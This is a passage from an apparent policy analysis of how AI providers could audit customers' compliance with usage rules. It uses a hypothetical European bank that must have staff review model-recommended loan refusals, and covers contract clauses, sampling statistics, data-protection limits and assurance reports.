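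Google's terms give it a reporting right similar to IBM's, but not for the models it hosts. Under Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer that installs Google software on its own systems must report its usage within 30 days of a reasonable request and help Google verify the report. Hosted services don't count as software. The *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require customers that run Google's models on isolated hardware to keep access logs, secure the rooms and escort visitors. These measures protect the model from theft, but Google couldn't learn from them whether a ministry was using it to track protesters. Google's main agreement may go further, since Google Cloud added terms in February 2023 to enforce its acceptable use policy.

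Microsoft has the strongest right to inspect. Its Customer Agreement lets it verify compliance at its own expense on 30 days' notice, according to an undated copy on a UK government website. Microsoft may send an independent auditor, and the customer must provide any documents the auditor reasonably requests and "visual access to systems running the Products". The agreement incorporates Microsoft's product terms, so this right would cover any rules on AI use in those terms.

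Even Microsoft's clause is a poor fit for restrictions on what a customer may use a model for. When Microsoft hosts the model, the system "running" it belongs to Microsoft, and a bank could argue, as Mars did, that the inspection doesn't cover its own files. The clause also specifies a remedy only for unlicensed use. The customer must buy the missing licences, and if they amount to 5 per cent or more of its total use, it must also pay for the audit and buy them at 125 per cent of the current price. In a version for US government customers, Microsoft limits the audit to compliance with licence terms.

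Banks are more used to inspecting their suppliers than being inspected by them. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires a bank's contract for a critical technology service to let the bank and its regulators inspect the supplier. Banks' lawyers therefore already have wording on access and confidentiality they could adapt.

### A hypothetical bank

In this invented example, a European bank uses a model with zero data retention (ZDR) to assess 120,000 loan applications a year. For 40,000 of them, the model recommends refusing the loan or offering less than the applicant asked for. The contract has a rule like Anthropic's that requires a qualified person to meaningfully review each of these recommendations before the bank acts on it.

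Zero data retention restricts what the provider stores, but the bank can keep its own copy of each recommendation. Lenders often have to keep such records. In the United States, for example, they must generally keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to assess it, for 25 months after telling the applicant the result.

Before agreeing on an audit, the two sides need to define a "meaningful" review, or they may end up in the same kind of argument as Oracle and Mars. They might agree that the reviewer must have current training and the authority to change the outcome, must open the application before the decision, and must record a reason. The audit clause could then look like this:

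| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The provider may order one routine audit every two years. It may order another if it gives written grounds, such as an applicant's complaint or missing records. |
| Notice | The bank gets 30 days' notice of a routine audit and five working days' notice of any other. It must preserve all relevant records from the day the notice arrives. |
| Scope | The auditor may examine refusals and reduced loans from the past 12 months, and the systems and records that show how the bank reviewed them. |
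| Auditor | Both sides agree on three firms when they sign. The bank rules out one, and the provider chooses between the other two. Each side pays half of a fixed fee. |
| Report | The provider learns how many cases the auditor sampled, how many failed and why, and how many the bank withheld. It receives no names, case files, prompts or lending criteria. |
| Remedy | A qualified person reviews every failed case again. If there are many failures, the bank must stop using the model for refusals until it passes a new audit. |
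| Disputes | A credit specialist whom both sides accepted in advance decides disputed cases within 15 working days. An arbitrator decides what the contract means. |
| Other uses | The provider may use the findings only to enforce the rule. It may not use them for sales, pricing or product development. |

Thirty days' notice does little harm here because the auditor is examining decisions the bank has already made, though it would be far too long for a suspected cyberattack. A dishonest bank could use the time to invent review records, so the auditor should compare them with backups and login data, which would be harder to forge consistently.

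Customers can negotiate limits of this kind, at least with Microsoft. Redress Compliance (2026), a consultancy that advises Microsoft's customers, reports that Microsoft has accepted 90 days' notice and a limit of one audit every 24 months, though the consultancy has a commercial interest in making these concessions sound achievable. It recommends asking for them at contract renewal, before any audit letter arrives.

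The remedy needs more detail, because most banks will have a few failures among the 300 cases an auditor reads. With up to three failures, the bank would only need to review those cases again. With 4 to 14, the auditor would also come back within six months. With 15 or more, the bank would have to stop using the model for refusals. The wide gap between these thresholds allows for chance in which cases are sampled. Three failures in 300 are consistent with a true rate between about 0.2 and 2.9 per cent. A bank that skipped one review in 100 would almost never reach 15 failures, whereas a bank that skipped one in ten almost certainly would.

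A payment to the AI provider, as in a licence dispute, would not help an applicant who was refused without anyone reading the decision, so the draft gives the applicant a second review.

The bank would also need the clause to take priority over the provider's standard terms. Otherwise, a few bad loan files could lead the provider to suspend the bank's fraud detection too, and no bank would welcome an audit with that risk. With Anthropic, giving the clause priority would require a document signed by both sides. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement, the parties could put the clause in the order form, which prevails over the rest of the contract. Anthropic's customers can also have Anthropic destroy their confidential information, so the clause should let the provider keep the audit report until any dispute is over.

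The ban on using findings for sales would be hard to enforce once someone at the provider had read them. Microsoft's agreement, for example, allows audit information to be used only to verify compliance, but another clause excuses employees who use what they remember of a customer's confidential information in developing products. The bank is better protected if the report leaves out its commercial plans.

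### What the auditor would examine

The auditor could start by checking the design of the lending software. Using a test copy, the auditor would enter an invented application, wait for the model to recommend a refusal and try to send the refusal letter without a reviewer's approval. If the software blocked the letter, the auditor would check the change records to see whether the block had been active all year.

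Next it would compare the access lists, which show who can approve a refusal and who can switch off the block, with staff and training records. If an employee left in March but her login approved 900 refusals in June, someone else must have used it, and the bank would struggle to show that this person was qualified.

Software can check the review records of all 40,000 cases in minutes and flag reviewers who worked too fast to have read the files. A reviewer who never changed a recommendation also deserves a closer look, although the recommendations may all have been right.

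The bank could plant errors to test whether slow reviews were careful, which review times can't prove. It would mix 50 invented applications into the reviewers' ordinary work. In each, the model would recommend a refusal because of an obvious mistake, such as a monthly income recorded as an annual one. The reviewers were probably reading the files if they caught 45 of these mistakes, but probably not if they caught only five. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. Nobody would lose a loan, because the applicants don't exist. The bank should spread the invented cases over several months, because the reviewers might be more careful than usual if they knew a test was under way.

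The auditor would then read a sample of real cases. It should draw them from the letters the bank sent to applicants, because a refusal that nobody reviewed may be missing from the review log. For each letter, it would look for the model's recommendation and the reviewer's reason, and check that the review took place before the letter was sent.

The provider could help check whether the bank has disclosed all its cases. Even under ZDR, it can count the requests from the lending account. If the account sent 120,000 requests but the bank could show records for only 70,000 applications, the auditor should ask what the other requests were for.

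### How many cases to read

Suppose a share *p* of the bank's refusals went out without a proper review, and the auditor reads *n* cases at random. The chance that any one case is in order is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are in order is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to read the following numbers of cases:

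| Share of cases in breach | Cases to read | Time at 20 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 20 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 100,000 hours |

The work in the last row would take one person more than 50 years, and the bank has only 40,000 cases. If exactly one of them were in breach, the auditor would have to read 38,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

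If half of the skipped reviews look genuine in the records, the auditor has to read about twice as many cases to have the same chance of finding a skipped review.

Review times can make the search much more efficient. Suppose the bank skipped 200 reviews, and 180 of them are among the 2,000 cases with the shortest review times. If the auditor read 100 cases drawn at random from all 40,000, it would have a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one skipped review. If it drew the 100 at random from the 2,000 fastest, it would expect to find nine.

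But a sample of suspicious cases can't show how common the problem is across the bank, and reviewers who know about the method could leave files open for longer to avoid suspicion. The auditor might therefore read 300 random cases and 100 suspicious ones. That would take about 133 hours and, at 200 euros an hour, cost roughly 27,000 euros. A large bank could easily afford that, but a small business might spend less than that on the model in a year.

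Sampling suits routine breaches that leave a record each time, such as skipped reviews, reviewers without training and, at a security firm, tests without a permission letter. An auditor can miss a few of these and still tell whether the rate is low. Sampling is almost useless for catching a single request for help with a biological weapon, or one employee who uses the model to track a former partner. To catch these, the provider needs a tip or a check that runs on every request.

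### Legal limits on what the bank can show

Even with a signed audit clause, the bank needs a legal basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to show loan files to an auditor. The GDPR lets a company use personal data to perform a contract with the person concerned, but loan applicants are not parties to the contract between the bank and the provider. The bank would probably rely on its legitimate interest in checking that its reviews work. It would have to weigh that interest against the applicants' interests and tell them about this use of their data.

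The GDPR also requires the bank to limit the data to what the audit needs. The auditor rarely needs to know who an applicant is to check whether a review took place, so it could read the files on the bank's premises with names and addresses hidden. Some applications mention an illness, and the law protects health data more strictly, so the bank should hide those details too.

But the same regulation gives the bank its own reason to keep good review records. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and its preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application. If an applicant complained, the bank would want to show that a person had considered the case.

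Bank confidentiality also limits disclosure. In England, a bank may generally disclose a customer's affairs only if the law compels it, the public interest or the bank's own interests require it, or the customer consents. In Switzerland, unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. The bank could ask for consent in its loan application form, but under the GDPR it should not treat that consent as freely given if the applicant can't get a loan without it. Hiding the applicants' identities is probably safer.

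Some documents must stay secret even if the applicant agrees to their release. When an American bank reports a suspected money launderer to the authorities, the law forbids it to reveal the report or its existence. The bank would have to remove such a report from a sampled file, and it couldn't explain why without revealing that the report exists. Under the draft clause, the provider therefore learns how many cases the bank withheld but not why.

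Legal privilege protects confidential communications between the bank and its lawyers. If the bank showed an outside auditor its lawyers' advice on whether its reviews were good enough, it might lose that protection, and an applicant who sued could then obtain the advice. The bank should therefore be free to withhold that advice. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the bank couldn't keep its review log from the auditor by sending a copy to its lawyers.

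Every withheld case weakens the result, because the bank could be withholding the worst ones. The bank's internal auditors, who can usually read these files lawfully, could certify whether each withheld case contained a review. If the bank withheld 30 of the 300 sampled cases, the provider would have to trust the bank's own employees for only a tenth of the sample. The audit would be worth little if the bank withheld half.

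### SOC 2, ISO 42001 and other assurance reports

The bank may offer an existing report, such as a SOC 2 report, to avoid another audit. Many companies request these reports from their technology suppliers. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives an opinion on an organisation's security controls and on any other subjects the organisation adds, such as privacy or the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

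ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. To certify a bank, an outside body checks that the bank has the policies, risk assessments and assigned responsibilities that the standard requires. The standard also includes controls meant to keep AI systems to their intended uses, so it is more relevant to usage terms than SOC 2 is.

A SOC 2 report or a certificate could save the auditor some work. If a recent SOC 2 report covers access to the lending system, for example, the auditor may not need to test all of those controls again. But the bank largely decides which systems a report or certificate covers, so a valid certificate could cover its customer service chatbot and leave out lending. Neither kind of examination normally tests compliance with a particular provider's usage policy, so a bank could pass both even if its reviewers approved refusals without reading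 them.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) fit the bank's position better, because they cover organisations that use other companies' AI. The guidelines call for an independent assessment at least once a year, and warn customers not to rely solely on audits of their providers. Auditors should examine how the customer monitors employees' use of AI and who has access, review samples such as prompt templates and change records, and check compliance with contracts. However, much of this work is confirming that a policy or process exists. An auditor could confirm that the bank had a procedure for human review without finding out how often its staff skipped it.

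An accounting firm could close this gap through an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement. The bank and the provider would specify the tests, such as drawing 300 refusal letters at random and checking whether a trained person had reviewed each case beforehand. The firm would report its findings without giving an overall opinion. The bank's SOC 2 auditor could add these tests to its regular visit at a lower cost, but the provider might prefer a firm that doesn't depend on the bank for other fees.
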